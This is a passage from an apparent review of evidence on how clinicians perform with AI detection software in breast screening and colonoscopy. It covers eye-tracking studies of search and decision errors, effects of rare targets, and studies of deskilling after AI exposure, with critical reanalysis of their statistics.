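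In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with AI, which was worse than the AI alone because they overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

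For breast screening, the pattern implies that readers should do better with software that is more accurate than a radiologist than they do without it, but perhaps not as well as the software alone. But the pattern is an average over very different tasks, and Agarwal's radiologists did not improve on average with an AI that was better than most of them.

The participants may also have had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results and found that most of the research left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were correct. Humans and AI together did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Screening readers face a similar problem, because a cancer that both they and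 the software missed may not be found for years.

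## Eye-tracking and visual search experiments

When a reader clears a woman whose cancer the software left unmarked, an eye tracker can help show whether the reader ever looked at the cancer, which is not clear from the decision alone. In the device described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), two infrared lights illuminate the radiologist's eyes and a camera captures the reflections. A computer uses the reflections to calculate where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

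A reader's eyes move across an image in jumps, resting briefly on one spot at a time. Each rest is called a fixation. Researchers use fixations to calculate coverage (the share of the image close to at least one fixation), the time before the reader first looks at the cancer, and dwell time (how long the reader's gaze stays on the cancer).

### Three ways to miss a cancer

A reader who never looks at a visible cancer makes a search error. One who looks at it but sees nothing unusual makes a recognition error, and one who notices something suspicious but decides it is harmless makes a decision error. Researchers usually separate recognition errors from decision errors by dwell time, which is how long the reader looked at the cancer. They assume that a long look means something seemed odd, but an eye tracker cannot record what the reader thought.

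Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, cite an earlier finding that roughly a third of missed lung nodules in lung cancer screening are due to search errors, meaning that people never look at the nodule.

The proposed explanations for CAD's harm predict different errors. If marks draw attention away from the rest of the image, or readers stop searching once they have checked the marks, readers should look at less of the image and make more search errors. If the absence of a mark reassures readers about something they have noticed, they should make more decision errors but search the image much as before. Anchoring on a low score should also cause decision errors, though readers might search low-scoring images less thoroughly too. Deskilling could cause any of the three types of error, but the errors should continue when readers stop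 using the software.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without software. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

People seem to miss rare targets more often for two main reasons. When they rarely find anything, they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses are slips of the hand, because someone who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row tends to press it again. Letting people correct their last answer reduces the effect but does not remove it, and neither does telling them to slow down.

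Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the cases they read. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, and they missed 12 percent.

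Other clinical studies found little or no effect of disease rarity. One, by David Gur and colleagues in 2003, measured performance on chest images by AUC. If rarity mainly makes readers more reluctant to report disease, AUC should hardly change, so the study's result is compatible with radiologists missing more disease when it is rare.

In the experiments in the last two sections, cancers usually made up a third to two-thirds of the cases, so readers were probably more willing to recall women than they would be in a clinic.

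### Marks can shrink the search

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe (2012) recorded the eye movements of 47 volunteers without medical training as they looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. Some volunteers saw marks from a simulated CAD system and others did not. In one experiment, the marks mainly indicated where the target might be. Volunteers with marks did better overall, but they searched less of the image and missed more of the unmarked targets than volunteers without marks.

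In the other experiment, the marks gave information about whether a letter was the target. Volunteers again searched less of the image, but they were not significantly worse at finding unmarked targets. So how much of an image people search is, by itself, a poor measure of harm.

The targets used in 2012 were common. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) compared common targets with ones that appeared in a tenth of the images, and found that misleading marks did more harm when targets were rare. The harm was smaller when volunteers had to click on a place to see the software's assessment of it.

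Eye tracking also supports a suspicion that came up repeatedly with the older mammography studies, that readers look less carefully at first when they know marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with non-experts doing a search task modelled on breast screening. Before the marks appeared, participants looked at less of the image than they did when no marks were coming.

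### Students searching mammograms for rare cancers

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has studied rare targets and marks together. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes five experiments, each with 24 participants, mostly in their early twenties. The researchers pasted images of real tumours into normal mammograms and trained the participants to recognise the tumours. In the simpler experiments, every target was the same cancer. In the others, the target could be any of four cancers or four benign masses, and participants had to report a mass and then say which type it was.

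When the software's simulated marks were available, a red box surrounded 60 percent of the cancers. Another 20 percent had a box in the wrong place, and 20 percent had no box. The results for cancers were:

| Share of cancers missed | No software | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer, in 50% of images | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| One cancer, in 2% of images | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
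| Eight masses, in 50% of images | 8.5% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Eight masses, in 4% of images | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

Without software, making cancers rare raised the miss rate from 0.7 to 10.2 percent for the single cancer and from 8.5 to 20.0 percent when there were eight masses. When the single cancer was rare and the software did not mark it, participants missed it 25.8 percent of the time, two and a half times the rate without software. Across marked and unmarked cancers, they missed about 11.5 percent with the software and 10.2 percent without it, so the marks did not help them find more cancers overall.

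The effect of rarity may explain much of this harm, because cancer was even rarer in the images that the software left unmarked. It was present in 2 percent of all images, but in only 20 of the roughly 3,750 without a box, or about 1 in 190. Participants cleared healthy images without a box in 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for healthy images in the experiment without software. That suggests a shorter search, though these experiments did not record eye movements.

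The comparison between participants with and without the software is weaker than it looks because the two groups were different people. Those with the software also viewed 5,000 images over five sessions, while those without it viewed 1,000. Practice or boredom could have made the group with the software faster and less careful.

The bottom row of the table seems to contradict the others, since participants missed fewer unmarked cancers than people without software did. But they also reported a mass in 32 percent of the healthy images without a box, compared with 13 percent for the group without software. They had a much lower threshold. The measure of discrimination used earlier, d′, takes that into account:

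| d′ for cancers among eight masses | No software | Unmarked | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses in 50% of images | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.14 |
| Masses in 4% of images | 1.96 | 1.44 | 0.77 |

These values are rough because they are calculated from group averages, again assuming equal variance. When masses were common, the absence of a box hardly affected discrimination. It mainly made participants less willing to report a mass, as would be expected if it reassured them. A box in the wrong place reduced discrimination in both experiments.

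Wrong boxes also affected how participants judged masses they had already found. In the larger of the two experiments with eight masses, participants correctly identified 74 percent of the unmarked cancers they detected but only 60 percent of those outside a box. They reported the rest as benign masses, so a failure to search does not explain these errors. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants had come to believe that anything the software did not mark was probably harmless.

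The timing of the marks also mattered in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), where participants searched mammograms of which 10 percent contained a cancer. Participants missed fewer cancers when marks appeared only after they had given a first answer than when marks were there from the start, with no increase in false alarms. With delayed marks they also looked at every image twice, so the second look may have helped as much as the delay. In a separate experiment where the marks were optional, participants asked for them on 34 percent of images. They missed more cancers than with automatic marks (32 percent compared with 26) but raised fewer false alarms (17 percent compared with 30).

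### Radiologists looked at less of the breast and did better

The effect on accuracy was quite different with trained radiologists and newer AI. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and other researchers had 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read them both with and without Transpara, the AI system used in the MASAI trial.

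| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

The rise in AUC, the fall in coverage and the extra second spent looking at the cancer were statistically significant. The other differences could be due to chance. The radiologists did not look at the cancer any sooner with AI, so it probably helped them more with judging suspicious areas than with finding them.

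Coverage of 11 percent understates how much of the breast radiologists see, because it counts only the parts within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, and radiologists also notice things in their peripheral vision. An AUC of 0.93 when reading without AI would hardly be possible if they saw nothing in the other 89 percent.

The researchers called the new pattern a more efficient search. They also acknowledged that steering radiologists' eyes might raise concerns about automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The averages in the table cannot show whether this bias occurred, because they combine the cancers the software scored highly with any it missed.

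Software does not always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a lung nodule or mass. When the software correctly boxed the lesion, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image overall. Their gaze also covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes first, so some of the difference may come from hurrying through the second reading.

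Accuracy on correctly marked lesions improved for all three. The 12 images where the software left a lesion unmarked and placed no other box had a different effect on each radiologist:

| Radiologist's experience | Found without boxes | Found with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 5 years | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 1 year | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The radiologist with five years' experience agreed with the software on about 95 percent of all images. This radiologist read the fastest and covered the least of the lungs, with or without boxes. A sample of three readers is too small to show how common such reliance is, but averaging their results would have hidden this radiologist's serious problem.

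### Endoscopists moved their eyes less but reacted no faster

Because the image moves during a colonoscopy, a growth may be visible for only a few seconds, so the software's speed could be an advantage. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* with 21 participants, 11 with endoscopy experience and 10 novices. Each watched 29 recorded clips twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes drawn by the GI Genius software and once without. Seventeen clips showed a single polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma), and in the other 12 the software had boxed only normal tissue.

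The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to box a polyp. Participants pressed a button after 2.97 seconds without the boxes and 2.90 seconds with them, a difference of only 0.07 seconds. After a box appeared, they may have spent time checking whether it was right. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, but the number of times they mistook normal tissue for a polyp rose from 4 to 6 with the boxes.

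Participants' eyes also travelled 6.5 percent less distance with the boxes, and 11 percent less in the clips without a polyp. Troya and colleagues thought participants might have been waiting for a box to appear. They wrote that this could be efficient but risks missing a polyp that the software does not detect.

The clips were poorly suited to testing that risk. Participants found nearly every polyp without help, which left little room for improvement, and the software eventually boxed even the difficult ones. Participants also could not move the camera, so the experiment could not test whether doctors waiting for boxes would steer it less carefully.

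*Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* reports that slower eye movements go with finding more adenomas, because viewers may not notice a small growth unless their gaze rests on it for about a tenth of a second. Slower eye movements also cover less distance in the same clip, so less eye travel may not be a bad sign in itself.

Where endoscopists look affects how often they find adenomas. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a Japanese trial in which researchers randomly assigned 400 patients to ordinary colonoscopy or colonoscopy with gaze feedback. In the feedback group, a high tone sounded when the doctor looked towards the edges of the screen and a low tone when the doctor did not. Doctors spent 33.7 percent of the time looking at the edges with feedback and 25.8 percent without it. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3 percent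 with feedback and 39.2 percent without, and examinations took about the same time in both groups.

The doctors knew which group each patient was in, and they did not find a larger number of advanced adenomas. Still, the trial is good evidence that changing how doctors look at the screen can change what they find. Doctors could miss some growths if detection boxes kept their eyes near the centre of the screen, but Troya's group measured how far the eyes moved, not how much time they spent at the edges.

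### Efficient search or neglect?

A narrower search may be an improvement. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* notes that when readers decide correctly, they have generally found the relevant area sooner and spent less time on the image. Experts can skip parts of an image because they know where abnormalities are likely, and good software could give other readers some of the same advantage.

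The difference is that an expert's search depends on the expert's own knowledge, while an assisted reader's search may depend on the software being right. The two explanations therefore make the same prediction for marked cancers and different ones for unmarked cancers. To separate them, researchers need to know how often readers look at an unmarked cancer and how often they recall the woman after looking:

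sensitivity = share of readers who look at the cancer × share of those who then recall the woman

(This ignores readers who notice the cancer out of the corner of the eye, or recall the woman for something else.) Suppose that 80 percent of readers look at a certain cancer without software and 75 percent of those recall the woman. Sensitivity is 60 percent. Now suppose that with software, which leaves this cancer unmarked, sensitivity falls to 45 percent. The eye tracker could reveal either of two causes:

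- only 60 percent of readers look at the cancer, and 75 percent of those still recall the woman, so the software has made them search less
- 80 percent still look at it, but only 56 percent of those recall the woman, so the software has changed their judgement

Searching less of the breast would be harmless if readers still looked at the unmarked cancer and recalled the woman as often as before. To test this, researchers would need to randomise the order of the two readings and include many unmarked cancers.

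The eye-tracking data from Taib and colleagues come closest to this test. On the cancers the AI missed, the ten British readers' sensitivity was 32 points lower with AI than without it, but their fixation rate was only slightly lower, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. A drop in sensitivity proportional to the drop in fixations would have been only 4 or 5 points. This suggests that most of the additional misses were recognition or decision errors, but it is not conclusive because the fixation rate does not show whether readers looked at the cancer.

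That fits the older British experiments, in which readers thinking aloud cited the absence of a mark as a reason to clear a woman. So for trained readers, current evidence better supports altered judgement than altered search as the explanation for missed cancers.

### From students to radiologists

Experiments with students are useful because researchers can show them thousands of mostly normal images. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the software marks 90 percent of the cancers, a radiologist will see an unmarked cancer on average once in every 2,000 mammograms. Collecting even 50 such cases at a realistic cancer rate would take about 100,000 readings.

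But Kunar's task differed from screening in ways that probably exaggerate search errors. The researchers placed each tumour so that participants could easily distinguish it once they looked at it, so most of the difficulty lay in finding it. Many real cancers are hard to recognise even when a radiologist looks at them. The participants' misses also harmed nobody, and they answered within a second or two, compared with about 30 seconds for the radiologists who read with and without Transpara. In the 2017 experiments, the red box was as large as a third of the image, much bigger than an ordinary CAD mark.

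Like the students, trained readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare and, in several experiments, when the software leaves them unmarked. The effects may differ in size. It is also unclear whether rarity makes misleading software more harmful for radiologists, as it did for Drew's volunteers. In Kunar's experiments, rarity greatly increased misses of unmarked cancers when participants had only one cancer to look for, but not when they had eight possible masses to look for, which is closer to a radiologist's job.

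## How doctors perform without AI after getting used to it

To test for deskilling, researchers need records of doctors' unaided work from before and after a clinic introduced AI. A clinic that always leaves the AI on has no later records of unaided work to compare.

Doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres kept doing some examinations without AI after it was introduced, because the centres had joined ACCEPT, a trial of AI in bowel screening that switches the software on or off automatically by date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared those unaided examinations with ones from before the software arrived.

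### Three detection rates from four centres

Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres introduced ENDO-AID, a detection system made by Olympus. Budzyń's group collected diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly three months before and three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived, to allow the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

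| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

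An ordinary trial would have covered only the second period, when doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with the software and 22.4 percent without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. But they had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they had any software, so their rate with it was still 3.1 points below their old rate. Neither difference is firmly established. The 2.9-point gain has a confidence interval from about −1.5 to 7.5, and the adjusted odds ratio for the software against the old baseline is 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02).

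Budzyń and colleagues suggested that using AI may also have made doctors' unaided work worse in other colonoscopy trials. If the same doctors treated patients with and without AI, the control group would then do worse than under ordinary care, and the benefit of AI would look too large. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without. If AI use had lowered the rate in every control group by 6 points, only 2 points of that 8-point difference would be a gain over earlier practice.

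Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, objected that the Polish argument depends on whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI. Observational studies in everyday practice have often found no benefit from AI, as the argument would predict if their baseline came from doctors who hadn't used it. But doctors there may also ignore the boxes the software draws, or leave it off. The large Veterans Health Administration study is harder to reconcile with the argument. Facilities given the device improved by 4.2 points on their own earlier rate, and the control doctors worked at other facilities. So the effect of AI use on control doctors can't explain all of AI's benefit, though it may inflate that benefit in some trials.

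Comparing the later rates with the old baseline is also fair only if nothing else changed. Anything that made adenomas harder to find that winter would have lowered both later rates, and in that case the software's 2.9-point gain could be real.

### Patients, workload and season

Men made up 45.4 percent of patients in the later unaided group, up from 38.0 percent before. Men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate by about half a point. The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. For age alone to explain a 6-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by 29 percentage points, which is unlikely given that the median fell by only three years. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

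The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients, which is a bigger worry. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

Suppose that 795 of the later patients were like the earlier ones and the other 587 came from the waiting list. The unaided rate would fall to 22.4 percent if doctors found adenomas in only about 14 percent of the waiting-list patients, half the usual rate. That would be a very large difference between people of similar age and sex, so the waiting list could plausibly explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

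In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors may have been tired or hurried because they had nearly twice as many patients. Withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out, would be an obvious way to check this, but Budzyń's group did not have that data.

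The rise in workload may partly reflect how the study selected patients. Before AI was introduced, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations. Totals this close to 200 would be unlikely if the study had included every eligible patient over three months. If the researchers stopped at about 200 per centre, the totals are poor evidence of how busy the centres were. Budzyń and colleagues treat the increase as real and attribute it mainly to the suspended programme.

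The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds season and general trends over time to the list. The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. Adenomas take years to grow, so the season can't change how common they are, but it can affect who comes in and how well staffed a clinic is. The study had no figures from the previous winter or from similar centres without AI, either of which would have helped a great deal.

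### How much depends on a few doctors

The drop was very uneven across the centres:

| Centre | Before AI | Afterwards, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from a 9.5-point fall to a 0.6-point rise. The detection rate also fell much more for the five female doctors (from 37.5 to 22.4 percent) than for the 14 male doctors (from 25.2 to 22.4 percent). If all the doctors had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them seen by the five women.

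Regression to the mean could explain why detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as Budzyń's group acknowledged. It does not easily explain the overall fall, because it should also have raised the rates at centres that started low, and those rates did not rise.

Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that in so small a dataset "my own ADR [adenoma detection rate] may vary by 8% or more" by chance. The doctors averaged 42 unaided examinations each before AI and 34 afterwards, so chance alone could move one doctor's rate by nearly 20 points. Much of this variation averages out across 19 doctors, and only four of them improved. But the statistical model accounts for lasting differences between doctors and apparently not for changes over time in each doctor's rate that are unrelated to AI, so the published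 intervals are probably too narrow.

These checks leave a real possibility that exposure to AI made doctors detect less when working without it, though the drop could well be much smaller than 6 points.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. The doctors averaged about 39 examinations with AI in the study, plus some early ones that the study left out. They did almost as many without AI over the same months, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

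The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully. In Troya's eye-tracking experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, viewers' eyes travelled less when the AI's boxes were available. But these doctors had no boxes on their days without AI, so a less active search would have to be a habit carried over from the other days. They also always knew whether the software was on, so some may have put less effort into examinations they had come to see as inferior.

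Recovery should look different under each explanation. If doctors were making less effort, they should recover as soon as they know that someone is watching their unaided detection rate. If they had formed a habit, it should fade over days or weeks of unaided work. If they had lost skill, the loss would persist even when they tried hard, and they would need practice or retraining to reverse it. Budzyń's data end on 9 March 2022, while the doctors were still alternating between working with and without AI, so we cannot tell from the data which of these happened.

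In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

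If attention had moved to something more useful, some other result should have improved. The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more dangerous kind, was almost the same before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063), so the lost detections seem to have been mainly of less dangerous growths. But the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.03 to 0.03, about half the original rate in either direction, so a substantial gain or loss is possible. Nobody measured where the doctors' attention went, so Van de Sande's group go too far when they write that the study shows it already being reallocated.

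Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, pointed out that the Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the loss might be greater for such lesions and called their own work "hypothesis-generating". They also described the result as reduced performance after AI withdrawal, which is misleading because the doctors were still using the AI on other days.

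### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023 and divided patients equally between the rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 of these patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on characteristics that affect detection, such as age, sex and the reason for the examination. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

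Okumura's group classed doctors whose detection rate before AI was at least 25 percent as high detectors and the rest as low detectors. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, which falls when doctors find adenomas more often than a set standard and rises when they find them less often. In examinations without AI, the high detectors' total fell far enough to cross the line for acceptable performance, which the researchers interpreted as faster learning. Low detectors showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

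The method is better at showing that doctors stayed above a standard than that they improved. Suppose the standard is 25 percent and a doctor's rate slips from 40 to 32 percent. The running total would still fall, only more slowly. Doctors chosen for their high rates would probably do well on this measure anyway. Over three years they may also have improved through experience, better equipment or knowing that researchers were tracking their rates. Any of these could hide some harm from AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

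The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the result reassuring, but noted that it came from one hospital and that the researchers included the software's developers. It also contrasted the study with Budzyń's, which it said found a decline after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. In fact, the Polish doctors in Budzyń's study kept using AI, and all of them were experienced.

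Both studies could be correct. Okumura's analysis includes 2,356 unaided examinations, or about 200 every three months. With so few, chance alone could move a three-month detection rate by 6 or 7 points, so the analysis might miss a temporary drop like the one in the Polish study.

### Did AI distract doctors from the serious growths?

*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at the Japanese hospital found adenomas in 40.5 percent of patients with AI and 32.4 percent without. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the study's supplementary data, adenomas over 5 millimetres, high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers were all significantly more common in the group without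 AI. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

Okumura's group gave the counts in *Reply to Henry and East*:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

These percentages cannot be shares of patients, because each group had 2,356 people and 79 out of 2,356 is 3.4 percent. They fit much better as shares of all the growths found, which would number about 1,700 without AI and about 2,300 or 2,400 with it. Finding more small growths lowers the share that are dangerous, even if doctors find just as many dangerous ones.

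The difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears when they are counted per patient, at 3.1 percent with AI and 3.4 percent without. The difference in invasive cancers remains, at 16 compared with 31. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 25 times, which is much weaker evidence than the reported p-value of 0.001 would be.

According to the reply, the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, large enough for doctors to see with or without AI, so the rooms without AI had probably received more patients with cancer. That explanation is reasonable, and the share of patients with an advanced growth was similar in both groups (4.1 and 4.7 percent), but it means the matching missed something about the patients. In any case, distraction by the software's boxes would be a harm while the software is on, and would not show that anyone had lost skill.

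### Removing the software in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for a lasting loss. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish and Japanese studies. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with the GI Genius system, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not depend on laboratory results.

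| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent 4-point gain disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The three with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the last 476 examinations, which pushed up the group's overall rate.

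For the experienced doctors, who are more like the Polish doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The bottom of that range corresponds to a fall of about 5 points, so the trial rules out a lasting loss the size of the Polish drop but not a moderate one. The experienced doctors had also used AI much more, for about 180 examinations each, so they should have lost more skill if using AI wears it away.

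However, the trial's polyp count leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, where much of the Polish loss may have been. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, without random assignment. The inexperienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some deskilling. Their patients in the last phase were also older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. The odds ratio does not adjust for either difference, so the change in patients could also have hidden some deskilling.

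Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish drop may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI altogether, which would point to habit or effort instead of lost skill. Their results fit that idea, but they never tested their own doctors unaided during the months of AI use, so those doctors may not have got worse in the first place. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, test everyone unaided at intervals, and continue testing after removing the software. Budzyń's group have called for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between the two ways of working.

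### Trainees

Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who learned with AI did acquire the skill, despite the concern that they might never do so. It followed six new doctors through their first 1,000 colonoscopies each after training, all performed without AI. Three had trained with ENDO-AID and three without.

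| First 3,000 unaided colonoscopies | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesion detection rate | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The researchers suggested that the first group had learned from frequent alerts during training to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. If so, training with AI can also build a good habit. But the study compares only three doctors with three others. Even if all three doctors trained with AI had outperformed the other three, differences in talent alone would produce that result one time in 20. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's rate precise, but the sample is still six doctors. The study was also retrospective, and withdrawal times were missing for 38 percent of the examinations.

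Small studies in radiology suggest that software can teach, at least when it is accurate and learners see enough cases. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 trainees learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software averaged 52, those taught by an expert 54 and those who studied alone 38. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes medical students who became better at spotting hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases. In another study, students who trained on only 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The participants in all these studies were learning something new, so the results are little evidence of whether established skills decay.

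### What is known about radiologists

Direct evidence of deskilling outside colonoscopy is scarce. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says there is none for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and that the concern comes from reader studies in other fields and from general theory.

Lehman's mammography study offers indirect evidence. The 107 American radiologists in it caught a larger share of cancers without the older software than with it, although half of them seldom read without it. Heavy use had apparently not ruined their unaided reading. But nobody knows how well they read before they had the software, and the comparison had the weaknesses described earlier.

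The other clue comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial, where the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. If working with AI had made their unaided reading worse, cancer detection in the control group should have fallen as the trial went on. The radiologists found 203 cancers among roughly the first 40,000 control women, or 5.1 per 1,000. They found 59 among the remaining 12,900 or so, or 4.6 per 1,000, when the earlier rate would have given about 65. Chance could easily explain a shortfall of six cancers. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a loss of, say, 10 percent, and if the radiologists' unaided reading had worsened in their first weeks with AI, that would have lowered the earlier rate too.

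## Tests of ways to arrange human review

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the benefits of AI while protecting readers from its errors. Each addresses a different cause of error, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

| Remedy | Error it targets | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Anchoring | Small experiments, mostly outside screening |
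| AI as a separate reader, with arbitration | AI's influence on the first judgement | Large studies in breast screening |
| Marks only when the AI is confident | Distraction by false marks | Screening programmes that use it, without a direct comparison |
| Explanations and heat maps | Following wrong advice | Experiments in mammography and general medicine |
| Warnings and training | Too much trust in the AI | One mammography experiment, plus recommendations |
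| Known cases hidden in routine work | Falling vigilance | A mammography study without AI |
| Regular work without AI | Deskilling | Indirect evidence from colonoscopy |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

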